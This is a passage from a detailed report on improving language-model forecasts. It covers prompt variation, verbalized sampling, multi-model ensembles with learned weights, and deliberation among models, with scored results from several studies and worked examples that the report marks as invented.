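| Consider pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Paraphrase the question | −0.008 |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 |
| Answer as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Simulate a dialogue | +0.009 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select forecasts | +0.033 |

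(A reference class is a group of past cases similar to the one in question, from which a forecaster takes a base rate.)

Only the last two changes had statistically significant effects, and both made the forecasts worse. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability with each piece of evidence, also produced the forecasts furthest from 50%, by 20 points on average, compared with 13 for the plain prompt. An analyst who added this instruction would have got more varied forecasts but also a good deal more error.

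These figures rate each prompt on its own, so they don't show whether averaging several prompts would help.

A model that argues both sides in one reply still gives only one estimate. To get two, a user could ask one run to make the best case for yes and another to make the best case for no, then ask each for its honest probability estimate and average the two. This is closer to Herzog and Hertwig's method, but it doubles the number of calls, and the results above don't test it.

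### Personas and specified assumptions

Giving a model different job titles has rarely produced useful variety. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found that using several personas gave a worse Brier score than one basic prompt, and so did examining base rates and breaking the question into parts. That result is for one older model, but the 2,368 personas in the ECB simulation also gave nearly identical inflation forecasts. Roles such as "sceptic" did somewhat better in Begin and colleagues' simulated market.

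Prompting a model to answer as someone with a particular job often leaves open what that person would believe about the question. A marine engineer, for example, might be confident or doubtful that the Skarvik tidal power station will be ready on time, by the end of 2030. If the prompt instead tells the model to assume that the environmental permit arrives by the end of 2028, the model has a definite reason to change its estimate.

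The answer is then a conditional forecast, which the user has to weight by the probability of the assumption. Suppose the model gives the station a 44% chance of opening on time with an early permit and 4% without one, and puts the chance of an early permit at 25%. The overall forecast is

0.25 × 44% + 0.75 × 4% = 14%

A simple average of 44% and 4% would be 24%, but that would give the early permit a 50% chance when it is unlikely. Using specified assumptions therefore requires at least one more estimate than using personas, to set the weights, and the accuracy of the result depends on those weights.

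### Five briefings against five clones

In *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, Jozefiak (2026) tested whether giving agents different, detailed briefings improves on repeating a single briefing. All ten agents were copies of Claude Opus 5 with the same tools and budget. Five shared a briefing that gave a general theory of why posts spread online. The other five each had a different briefing. Three specialised in Hacker News, Reddit or X, one considered only whether a topic had been popular over the past month, and one judged the post alone, with no recent information.

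Each morning, the agents saw 30 new posts from the three sites and estimated the chance that each would pass a set level of popularity within 48 hours. A program checked the results. Jozefiak fixed the scoring rule and the possible conclusions in advance, and required the differently briefed agents' forecasts to be less correlated than the clones'. If they weren't, the briefings had to be rewritten before any result counted.

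On the first night, the differently briefed agents gave different rationales, citing such things as Reddit's moderators or the author's following on X. Yet on 26 of the 30 posts their forecasts were within 5 percentage points of one another, so the rationales made the panel look more diverse than its forecasts were. The average correlation between agents was 0.909 with different briefings and 0.959 among the clones. Jozefiak reports that the briefings did keep the agents distinct over the full trial.

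Over 14 nights and 4,130 scored forecasts, the differently briefed agents had a pooled Brier score of 0.0225, compared with 0.0275 for the clones, and won on nine nights. But forecasting the same number for every post tied both groups. Jozefiak attributes the tie to having made up a base rate that was wrong by a factor of 15.

Such low scores are easy to get when the event is rare. If 2% of posts become popular, a forecaster who answers 2% every time scores 0.0196, and one who always answers 9% scores 0.0245. Neither can tell a popular post from an unpopular one, yet their scores differ by as much as the two groups' did, so a wrong base rate alone could produce a gap like this.

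The trial was also small. Ten agents judged each post, so the 4,130 forecasts cover only about 413 posts. At a rate of 2%, about eight of those would become popular. The result is too weak to show that different briefings don't help, but it does show why such a trial needs a constant forecast for comparison as well as a panel of clones.

### Asking in other languages

Translating a question could bring out different knowledge, because a model may have learned about a subject from different texts in different languages. Simply Curious' *How I tried to build a crowd of AIs*, a blogger's account of a 2026 home experiment, provides minor evidence on other methods. The experiment used four small models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions. In tests on a single model, rewording the questions and adding personas did not help, while averaging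 repeated guesses helped a little.

Asking in Chinese, Hindi or Spanish changed which questions the model missed. But when it was wrong in two languages, it chose the same wrong answer 53% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if it chose at random among the wrong options. A vote among the languages scored lower than the best single language.

A model that is weaker in Hindi will miss some extra questions in that language, which makes its errors look more varied but adds nothing useful to a vote. Translation mistakes would do the same. Tempting wrong options may account for part of the 53%, as in Kim and colleagues' study. The four different models matched on 72% of their shared mistakes, so changing the language seems to have varied the wrong answers more than changing the model did, though perhaps only by adding random errors.

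None of these questions was a forecasting question. Translation might be more useful for a forecaster with web search, since a question in Portuguese could lead it to Brazilian newspapers that an English search would miss. The benefit would then come from the new evidence, and an English prompt that asked for Portuguese sources might work just as well. The user also has to pay for translation and check that the resolution rule still means the same thing.

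### Verbalized sampling

The methods so far collect answers from separate calls. Verbalized sampling, the method that gives Zhang and colleagues' paper its name, asks for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. It works as follows:

1. The user asks for five possible responses, each with its text and a numerical probability.
2. The prompt tells the model to sample at random from all possible responses, or only from unlikely ones, for example those with a probability below 0.10.
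3. The user repeats the request in new calls until there are enough responses. Thirty responses take six calls instead of thirty, although the model writes about as much text in total.
4. If the task needs only one response, a program picks one at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

Verbalized sampling asks a model for several replies with their probabilities. It relies on the tendency of models trained by preference optimization to give the most typical reply to any request. A request for a joke typically gets one well-worn joke, while a request for five jokes with their probabilities gets a varied list. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for the name of a US state, models kept giving a few, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated for the 50 states were close to how often each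 appears in a large collection of web text.

Models are apparently better at describing a spread of answers than at producing one over many calls. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model that was supposed to vary its digits answered 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. One remedy it tests is to tell the model to draw a random number and look up the matching answer. A user can have ordinary software do that step instead, since it can draw numbers without favouring any digit.

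In creative writing, verbalized sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking directly. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones. On poems by the 70B Tulu model after DPO, it nearly tripled the variety score, restoring it to about two thirds of the pretrained model's. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

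| Task | Asking directly | Asking for a list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain request for a list is worth trying before adding probabilities. For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, and the probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found much the same on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, asking for all of them covered 92.8% of the possibilities. Asking for probabilities as well lowered the figure to 87.2%, and Zhang and colleagues' original prompt covered 77.6%. With the small Llama 8B, adding probabilities helped slightly (93.8% against 92.4%).

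Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on creative writing, simulated conversations, open-ended questions, practice problems for training, random numbers, common sense and safety, but not on forecasts. There seems to be no published test on resolved forecasting questions. The simulated conversations come closest to such a test because they ended with a decision about how much to give to charity, which could be compared with what people had actually given. Verbalized sampling brought the simulated amounts closer to the real ones.

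Asking a model for several estimates in one reply may be less useful in forecasting than in other tasks. How often an outcome appears in web text is a fair guide to how people write about it, but not to how likely it is. The estimates are also not independent draws, since each one depends on those before it and the prompt tells the model to make them differ. Their spread may reflect that instruction more than the model's uncertainty.

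Sampling only unlikely responses is particularly risky. If each of five scenarios has a probability below 0.10, their total probability is below 0.50, and averaging them ignores everything else that could happen. It is better suited to finding scenarios that the user has overlooked. The user can then estimate their probabilities separately.

### Opinion fuzzing

Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting tools, has proposed combining several of these methods in what he calls "opinion fuzzing". The user asks several models the same question, in several wordings and from several simulated perspectives, then studies what makes the answers change instead of just averaging them. The name comes from software testing, where fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs to see how it behaves.

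In Gooen's example, a single model estimates about a 65% chance that US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. Varying the model, wording and perspective produces answers that span 50 percentage points. An investor would want to know about that range and which change caused it. Gooen suggests that a language model could also design the experiment, using the first answers to choose which variations to try next.

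By Gooen's figures, 400 short calls without research cost about $0.11 to $3.80, depending on the model. At FutureSearch's $0.55 a run, 400 forecasts with web searches would cost $220, so fuzzing a researched forecast is practical only with far fewer runs.

Gooen notes several limits to the proposal. If none of the models has the relevant information, they may agree closely on a wrong answer. Shared training data makes them less independent than they look. It is unclear what background research to give them, and personas may not reproduce the disagreements of real experts. Gooen wants the personas tested before they become a core part of the method.

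The range also depends on which variations the user tries. Ten cautious rewordings of a question will produce a narrow range, and adding one strange persona will widen it. The range therefore measures how sensitive the model is to those particular changes and is not a confidence interval.

### A worked example

The Skarvik question shows how a user might vary reference classes and assumptions in practice. All the estimates below are invented.

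1. Write down the question, the resolution rule and the evidence, and keep them and the model the same throughout.
2. Ask the model for a list of reference classes and assumptions that could change the answer. Remove duplicates and irrelevant ones, and write a short brief for each that remains.
3. Ask the question with each of four briefs, four times each, in separate calls. Also ask it 16 times with a plain prompt, so that both methods use the same number of forecasts.
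4. Save every estimate with its brief and date before the question resolves.

The plain prompt gives an average of 20%, and the briefs give these results:

| Brief | Estimates (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the nine earlier tidal stations | 20, 22, 22, 24 | 22% |
| Start from power projects still unbuilt four years before their deadline | 10, 12, 12, 14 | 12% |
| Start from projects that needed a permit from the same ministry | 6, 8, 8, 10 | 8% |
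| Consider an early and a late permit separately, then weight them | 12, 14, 14, 16 | 14% |

The average of all 16 estimates is 14%. The first three briefs give different estimates of the same probability, so averaging them is reasonable. The fourth brief's estimates already include the weighting of its two scenarios, as in the earlier calculation. The second and third briefs probably include many of the same delayed projects, so their low estimates are not independent evidence and don't justify extremizing the average.

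The user can check immediately whether the briefs affected the estimates. Estimates from the same brief have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the briefs made no difference, the averages of the four estimates from each brief would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Those averages actually have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so the briefs clearly changed the answers.

That doesn't make the variation useful. A brief that told the model to add ten points to every forecast would pass the same check.

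### Scoring variation on resolved questions

One outcome can't show whether the briefs help either. The best score goes to the brief with the lowest estimate if the station opens late, and to the one with the highest if it opens on time. The user has to repeat the procedure on many questions and compare the average of the briefs with the average of the plain runs.

The table shows three invented results, using Brier scores averaged over all the questions. The last column follows from the other two by the ambiguity decomposition.

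| Sixteen forecasts per question | Mean score of single forecasts | Spread | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.1805 | 0.0005 | 0.1800 |
| Briefs that add useful variation | 0.1805 | 0.0045 | 0.1760 |
| Briefs that add noise | 0.1858 | 0.0045 | 0.1813 |

Both sets of briefs produce forecasts with nine times the spread of those from the plain prompt, so the spread can't show which set is better. The useful briefs make individual forecasts no worse, so the average gets the full benefit of the extra spread. The noisy briefs make individual forecasts so much worse that the average is worse too, despite the extra spread.

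Luck in the outcomes can easily hide a gain of 0.004. If the two averaged forecasts typically differ by 5 percentage points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 per question. Detecting the gain with 80% probability would then take about 1,200 resolved questions. Scoring against a market price that the model hasn't seen would take fewer questions.

When users try many briefs, some will do well by chance, so users should choose briefs on one set of questions and test them on another. Douven did this when weighting models, fitting the weights on 160 older questions and scoring them on 94 that resolved later. If dropping a brief doesn't change accuracy on the test questions, the user can save the cost of running it.

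## Combining forecasts from different models

Adding a model from another company brings in different knowledge and training, which rewording a prompt does not. In the simulated market described earlier, the mistakes of small models from different companies were less alike than those of copies of one model. But an extra model can make the average forecast less accurate, and users have to choose which models to include before they know which will be right.

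### Twelve models against 925 people

In an early test, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the median forecast of twelve models with that of the human participants in a Metaculus tournament, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to small open ones such as Mistral 7B. They answered 31 yes/no questions from the tournament three times each, usually within two days of a question opening, and the median was taken over all their answers. Of the human participants, 925 made at least one prediction.

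The models' median had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human median 0.19. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The gap between models and humans was not statistically significant (p = 0.85), but with so few questions the study could rule out only a gap larger than about 0.08, which is more than 40% of the human score.

The panel did better than its typical member but worse than its best one. The twelve models averaged 0.23 individually, and GPT-4 scored 0.15. GPT-4's lead could be luck on 31 questions, though many users would have chosen GPT-4 at the time. Averaging mainly protected against choosing a bad model, such as Cohere's Coral, which scored 0.38.

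The models' answers averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved yes. Chance alone would typically move that share by up to 9 points, so the 12-point gap is weak evidence by itself of a bias toward yes. Spiro later found similar biases of 7 to 14 points in three other models on 568 questions, which makes the evidence more convincing. Combining models from companies in six countries evidently did not remove the bias.

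In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 made forecasts, then revised them after seeing the median human forecast. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's original forecast with the human median did slightly better, at 0.13 and 0.14. Schoenegger and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but their test treats three runs on the same question as independent observations.

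### How to spend five forecasts

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic asked which models a user should choose when limited to five forecasts per question.

They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on forecasting questions. Each model answered 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus's bot tournament of spring 2025 three times. The score was

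100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if it is right and loses 132 if it is wrong.

Five forecasts can be divided among five models in 126 ways. Aitchison and colleagues scored the 101 combinations that take at most three forecasts from any one model. They then excluded each model in the best combination in turn and looked for the best combination without it.

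| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Points lost without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | under 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | under 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace, although it ranked third on its own. Gemini, GPT-5 and Kimi made forecasts that were more similar to one another than to Grok 4's. GPT-5 and Gemini were nearly interchangeable, and combining their forecasts in any proportion gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two.

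A weaker model can be a more valuable addition than a stronger one if its errors are less correlated with those of the existing model. Suppose a user averages one model's forecasts with those of a second. If the second is equally accurate and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the expected squared error falls by 5%. If the second has a squared error 30% larger but the correlation is only 0.3, it falls by 25%. Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their survey of forecasting agents.

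The evidence that Grok 4 is such a model is weaker than it looks in the table. Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals and treat the ranking as more reliable than the sizes of the gaps. As a rough estimate, replacing one of five forecasts with another that is 15 percentage points away moves the average by 3 percentage points. If each event had a 70% chance of happening, luck in the outcomes would then typically produce a gap of about 0.9 points between the two teams over 113 questions. Grok's gap is 1.7 points, about twice that.

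They also chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it. Under this procedure, removing a model can never improve the best team's score, because the 40 teams without Grok are among the 101 they chose from. Removing a model would probably worsen the best score somewhat even if the models were interchangeable.

The conclusion that the best team never consists of a single model follows from the limit of three forecasts per model, which excluded such teams. The mixtures of two and three models are better evidence, because a single model could have received all the weight. The best mixture of the fine-tuned model, Gemini and GPT-5 gave them weights of 0.56, 0.26 and 0.18.

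All five models read the same evidence, which the researchers had collected beforehand, so differences between models came only from how they used it. Runs that search separately, as in FutureSearch's test, can also differ in what they find. A test with fixed evidence therefore probably understates the value of asking one model several times, and may also understate the differences between models.

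### Can two weaker models beat the strongest?

Peng and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the user has no access to the best model. They took the forecasts of 70 models from ForecastBench, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and formed 16 overlapping groups. Each group had 7 to 18 models that had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. They tested whether each pair of weaker models in a group could beat the group's strongest model, for a total of 1,121 pairs.

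They used half of each group's questions to learn how much weight each member of a pair should get, then scored the pair on the other half. They compared two ways of applying the weights. Linear weights multiply the probabilities themselves:

f = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

with 100% as the maximum. Log-odds weights multiply the logarithms of the odds instead:

log(f / (1 − f)) = w₁ log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

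In both cases the weights cannot be negative, but they don't have to add up to 1.

| Method | Groups where some pair matched or beat the strongest model | Share of all pairs that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Learned linear weights | 11 of 16 | 28% |
| Learned log-odds weights | 8 of 16 | 7% |
| Simple average | 8 of 16 | 6% |

The figure of 11 groups counts each group in which at least one pair did well enough on the test questions, and the largest group had 136 pairs to choose from. Nobody chose the winning pairs in advance. A user who picked a weaker pair at random and learned linear weights for it would have matched the strongest model 28% of the time and come within 5% of its score 65% of the time. But the researchers also used the test questions to identify the strongest model, so a user wouldn't have known in advance which model that was either.

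Some combinations beat the strongest single model only slightly. In a group that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best pair with log-odds weights scored 0.145 and the strongest model scored 0.147. Both scores had a margin of error of more than 0.01.

### When weights correct a bias

The large gap between linear and log-odds weights suggests that much of the benefit came from something other than diversity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large were the best pair in one group under both methods. Their linear weights were 0.45 and 0.23, which add up to only 0.68, while their log-odds weights were 0.40 and 0.41.

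Suppose Claude forecasts 60% and Mistral 70%. A simple average gives 65%, the log-odds weights give 62%, and the linear weights give 43%. Log-odds weights without a constant term can move a forecast towards or away from 50%, but if both forecasts are above 50%, the combined forecast will be too. Linear weights that add up to less than 1 lower every forecast, so they can correct a lean towards "yes". The correction is crude, because even if both models answer 99%, the combined forecast is only 68%.

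In the five groups where combining two models improved most on the strongest single model, the best pair's linear weights summed to between 0.66 and 0.79. These groups were mostly models from 2023 to early 2025. In the groups with the newest models, the weights summed to about 1 and the gains were smaller. The older models probably overestimated the probability of many of these events, and the lower weights corrected for this.

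Peng and colleagues tested this explanation by recalibrating each weaker model separately, with a formula that can correct both a lean in one direction and over- or underconfidence. A single recalibrated model matched the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. They conclude that combining models has a benefit beyond recalibration.

That is plausible, but the control favours the pairs. In the largest group, the best of 136 pairs was compared with the best of only 17 recalibrated models, so the top pair was more likely to owe its score to chance. The strongest model was also never recalibrated. Recalibrating it would show whether the weaker pairs can beat it when biases are removed from both.

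### Why more models did not help

With learned linear weights, at least one pair succeeded in 11 groups, at least one team of three in 12, and at least one team of four or five in 11. In the group with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, the best score was about 0.152 for every team size.

A larger combination of models can match a smaller one on the training questions by giving the extra models zero weight, so its score on those questions cannot be worse. Scores on new questions stayed flat, which means that any gains from the extra models in training did not carry over. Two weights are also enough to correct a bias the models share, which leaves less for a third model to improve.

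The practical benefits were also limited. A pair that cost less than the strongest model, based on input text prices, matched it in 2 of the 16 groups. Pairs of open-weight models matched a closed model in 3 of 10 groups.

All these results come from splitting the questions at random, so the models answered the training and test questions in the same period. A user who learns weights this year and applies them next year has a harder problem, since the models and their biases may have changed.

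### Disagreement as a signal

Douven used the more realistic order, learning weights from older questions and testing them on the 94 clean ones described earlier. The models had no web search. The scores on the later questions were:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Formula using two models | 0.243 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

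Logistic regression, which here converts a weighted sum of the 15 forecasts into a probability, had the lowest (best) score. However, only two of the methods beat a constant answer of 50%, both narrowly. The simple average did much worse than always answering 50% because the models were often confident and wrong.

The learned weights extracted some information. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the regression assigned the higher probability to the one that happened 63% of the time, while the simple average did no better than chance. But much of the regression's improvement in Brier score probably came from avoiding extreme forecasts. It beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from a minority of questions where the average was badly wrong.

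Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so the combined forecast fell when one of them gave a higher probability. Douven interprets this as evidence that the regression uses disagreement between models. Models whose errors were less correlated with the others' also tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), while individual accuracy made almost no difference. With only 15 models, that correlation falls just short of statistical significance. Negative weights are also common when a regression has many similar inputs, and they can change a lot from one sample to another.

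The two-model formula is a purer example of disagreement as a signal. Douven had a program search for simple formulas that imitate the neural network, and it found

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p_Gemini − p_Haiku)))

where the inputs are the forecasts of Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. If Gemini says 80% and Haiku 40%, the formula gives 60%. If both say 95%, it gives 50%, which would be a strange way to treat two forecasters who agree. Its answers always lie between 27% and 73%, so it cannot be badly wrong on any question. That alone explains most of its advantage over the simple average.

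The test also isn't independent of the training data, because the program derived the formula from a network trained on Douven's original 208 questions, which include 48 of the 94 test questions. A user should not expect the difference between these two models to predict future events.

### What working systems do

According to Aitchison and colleagues, most bots in forecasting tournaments give retrieved evidence to an off-the-shelf language model and combine several answers from it. Most of the prize winners Metaculus surveyed also combined forecasts, but this doesn't show that combining made them win, since many losing bots may have done the same.

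Developers' reports say more about what each step contributes. The AIA Forecaster, built by a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, starts with ten runs of the same forecasting agent. Each run chooses its own searches. Alur and colleagues tried several ways of combining them on 498 ForecastBench questions:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.118 to 0.120 |
| A model picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.119 |
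| A model reads all ten and writes a new forecast | 0.117 |
| Simple average of the ten | 0.114 |
| A supervisor model searches again to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Full system, including a final adjustment | 0.108 |
| Median of human superforecasters | 0.111 |

The improvement from one run to the average of ten means, by the ambiguity decomposition, that the runs typically differed from their average by about 7 percentage points. That is more than the 4 points among seven companies' models at the World Cup, although the questions were very different. Repeated runs of one system can evidently vary considerably if each does its own research. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five runs.

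A supervisor model asked to judge the ten forecasts did worse than the average of them, because it gave too much weight to outliers. It improved on the average only when it could search for new evidence. The supervisor identifies points on which the runs differ, such as the base rate, and searches for the answer. The system then uses the supervisor's forecast only if the supervisor reports high confidence, and otherwise keeps the average.

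The final adjustment is the extremizing described earlier, with an exponent of √3, or about 1.73. It turns 60% into 67% and 70% into 81%, and it contributed at least as much as averaging did. The adjusted simple average and the full system have the same score in the technical report, 0.1076, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds once the adjustment is applied.

Combining forecasts from very different sources can also improve accuracy. On 1,610 forecasts for 322 events from an active prediction market, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A blend with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster scored 0.106, better than either. These figures imply that the system and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points. Including the AIA Forecaster helped because its forecasts differed so much from the market's without being much less accurate.

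Blending the AIA Forecaster's forecasts with the market price did not help on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, where the blend scored 0.079 and the AIA Forecaster alone scored 0.075. But the AIA Forecaster already had the market price in its prompt when it scored 0.075, so adding the price again could hardly provide new information.

Combining Claude, Gemini and GPT runs improved FutureSearch's forecasts over a single run by about as much as combining ten runs of one agent improved the AIA Forecaster's. Neither developer compared a mixed panel with an equally large panel of one model, so these reports don't show which is the better use of the money.

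### Forecasts of COVID-19

*The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, November 2026) found little benefit from diversity in a setting with far more data. It examined weekly forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Britain and France from March 2021 to March 2022. The forecasts came from statistical and epidemiological models built by independent research teams, not from language models.

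One study took the median forecast of every possible combination of the models available in each country and compared it with the median of all the models. Accuracy usually improved most as the number of models rose from two to four, then levelled off or improved slowly. Larger combinations also varied less in quality, so it mattered less which models they contained. *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024) had reached a similar conclusion for influenza and COVID-19 in the United States, where reliable accuracy required more than three models.

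To look for an effect of diversity, Becker and colleagues then compared combinations of a single type of model, such as purely statistical ones, with combinations of several types. They also measured how far apart the members' predictions were. Neither the mix of types nor the distance between predictions had a clear relationship with accuracy, though few combinations contained only one type.

The researchers also tried choosing the models that had done best over the previous four weeks. This beat the median of all the models in some countries and did worse in others. Some small combinations beat the full set over the whole year, but the researchers couldn't identify them in advance from recent performance. They recommend collecting about four to six models and taking the plain median of their forecasts.

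### Why the results differ

Hindsight explains part of the difference between this study and the work on language models. Both Aitchison and colleagues and Peng and colleagues report the combinations that looked best after they had seen the test results. Becker and colleagues also found good combinations in hindsight, but most of the advantage disappeared when they had to choose combinations using only past scores.

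Becker and colleagues point out that their pool of epidemic models had no near-identical members and no clearly poor ones. A panel of language models often has both, especially if several members are copies of one model. Replacing a fifth copy of GPT-5 with Grok could therefore help a lot, even if replacing one independently built epidemic model with another makes no visible difference.

Their measures of diversity may have missed whether the models make different errors, which is what matters. Different types of model can make the same mistake, and a wide spread of predictions may only mean that one of them is bad. Becker and colleagues suggest checking instead whether models are wrong on the same dates.

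The median can also hide a useful dissenting forecast. If four models forecast 60%, 61%, 62% and 63% and a fifth forecasts 30%, the median is 61% and the mean is 55%. Lowering the fifth forecast to 5% would not change the median. This insensitivity protects the combined forecast from a broken model, but it also limits what a model like Grok can contribute. It probably doesn't explain the COVID-19 result, though, because accuracy improved with the number of models in much the same way when the researchers used the mean.

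Learned weights seem to help in some studies and not in others partly because small changes in weight have little effect. If two weights add up to 1, moving one of them away from its best value by an amount x raises the expected Brier score by

x² × (mean squared difference between the two forecasts)

If two models typically differ by 10 percentage points, a weight that is 0.2 away from the best one raises the Brier score by only 0.2² × 0.1², or 0.0004. Even for the AIA Forecaster and the market, which differed by about 21 points, equal weights would have scored about 0.107, compared with 0.106 for the best weights.

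Learning the weights can easily worsen the Brier score by more than that. With 100 resolved questions and forecasts that typically differ by 10 points, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.4, which adds an average of about 0.0016 to the score. Equal weights are then the safer choice unless one model is clearly much better. With the same 100 questions, one could estimate a panel's average lean to within about 4 or 5 points, which is precise enough to detect a lean of 12 points.

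## Letting models see one another's reasons

An average uses only the forecasters' numbers, so it leaves out whatever one of them knows and the others don't. In deliberation, forecasters see one another's estimates or reasons and then revise their own. This can spread a fact from one forecaster to the whole panel, but it can also pull everyone towards the view most of them started with.

### How discussion changes an average

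Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance that the Skarvik tidal power station will open on time. All three know that two of nine earlier stations opened on time, and two of the forecasters answer 22%. The third also knows that the company building the station is close to bankruptcy, and answers 4%. Their average is 16%.

If the third forecaster explains its low estimate, the other two can check the company's accounts and lower their own estimates to about 4%. If the three exchange only numbers, the other two can't tell whether the 4% reflects knowledge or a mistake. The third may then defer to the majority and change its answer to 20%, which raises the average to 21%.

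Forecasters can move closer to agreement without improving their average forecast. If each one moves halfway towards the group's average, that average and its error stay the same. The forecasters' individual scores still improve, because part of each one's error was the distance from the average. A fair test of discussion therefore compares the score of the group's average after discussion with its score before, rather than with the individual scores.

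Psychologists have studied the problem in people since 1985 with hidden-profile tasks. Each member of a group receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and only the combined facts reveal the best option. According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), people in these groups mention shared facts more often than private ones and prefer to pass on facts that support the option they already favour. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which these groups found the right answer significantly less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

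### Three models or three copies

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested deliberation on all 202 yes/no questions from Metaculus's spring 2025 bot tournament. Each group consisted of either one each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them. The members first made separate forecasts. Each then reviewed the other two members' forecasts and reasons, and could revise its own forecast.

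The evidence came from people's comments on Metaculus, which Gemini condensed into three summaries per question. In half the trials every member received all three summaries, and in the other half each member received a different one.

Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast by log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.693.

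| Group | Summaries per member | Before | After | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | All three | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | One each | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | All three | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | One each | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Deliberation improved the mixed groups' log loss by about 4%. With all three summaries, their Brier score fell from 0.162 to 0.153. Groups of copies of the same model did not improve and may have got slightly worse, mostly because of Gemini, whose log loss rose from 0.651 to 0.703 when every copy had all the summaries.

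The evidence for the gain is moderate. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a standard correction would raise the p-value of 0.017 to about 0.07. The evidence for a difference between mixed groups and groups of copies is stronger. When every member had all the summaries, the changes in the two kinds of group differed by 0.040, about 2.5 times the standard error implied by the published figures.

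It is less clear why the mixed groups improved. Xu and colleagues point out that the study did not measure whether the different models made different errors. The study's use of medians could also explain the improvement. Suppose three models forecast 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 20% and the mean is 30%. If each model moves halfway towards the mean, the forecasts become 20%, 25% and 45%, and the median rises to 25%. Discussion may have done little more than move the median closer to the mean, which a user can calculate without any discussion. Copies of one model usually give similar forecasts, so their median would hardly move. Scoring the mean of the first-round forecasts would show whether this explains the improvement.

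### Why the extra information did not help

Schneider and Schramm expected deliberation to help most when each member had a different summary, because members would then have new information to share. But the gain was about the same as when every member had all three summaries, so they checked whether the summaries were useful by comparing individual forecasts made with none, some or all of them. Forecasts made with some or all of the summaries were not significantly more accurate than those made with none.

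The information may still have been useful. In the trials with different models, having all three summaries lowered log loss by an estimated 0.038, nearly twice the gain from deliberation. The standard error was 0.039, so the true benefit could be anywhere from nothing to about 0.11. The test was too imprecise to detect the size of effect sought in the study.

The summaries also varied greatly in usefulness. One question was whether new claims for unemployment benefit in the United States would exceed 220,000 in a week in June 2025. The first summary gave the latest weekly figure, 247,000, and the third listed the states where claims had risen or fallen most. A forecaster with the first summary has most of the information needed to answer the question, while one with the third has almost nothing useful to share with the others.

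Schneider and Schramm also read the rationales and thought the ones written with more information looked better and cited relevant facts. The forecasts were not measurably better, so anyone who judged the panel by its rationales would have overestimated the benefit of the extra information.

### Discussion or a move towards 50%?

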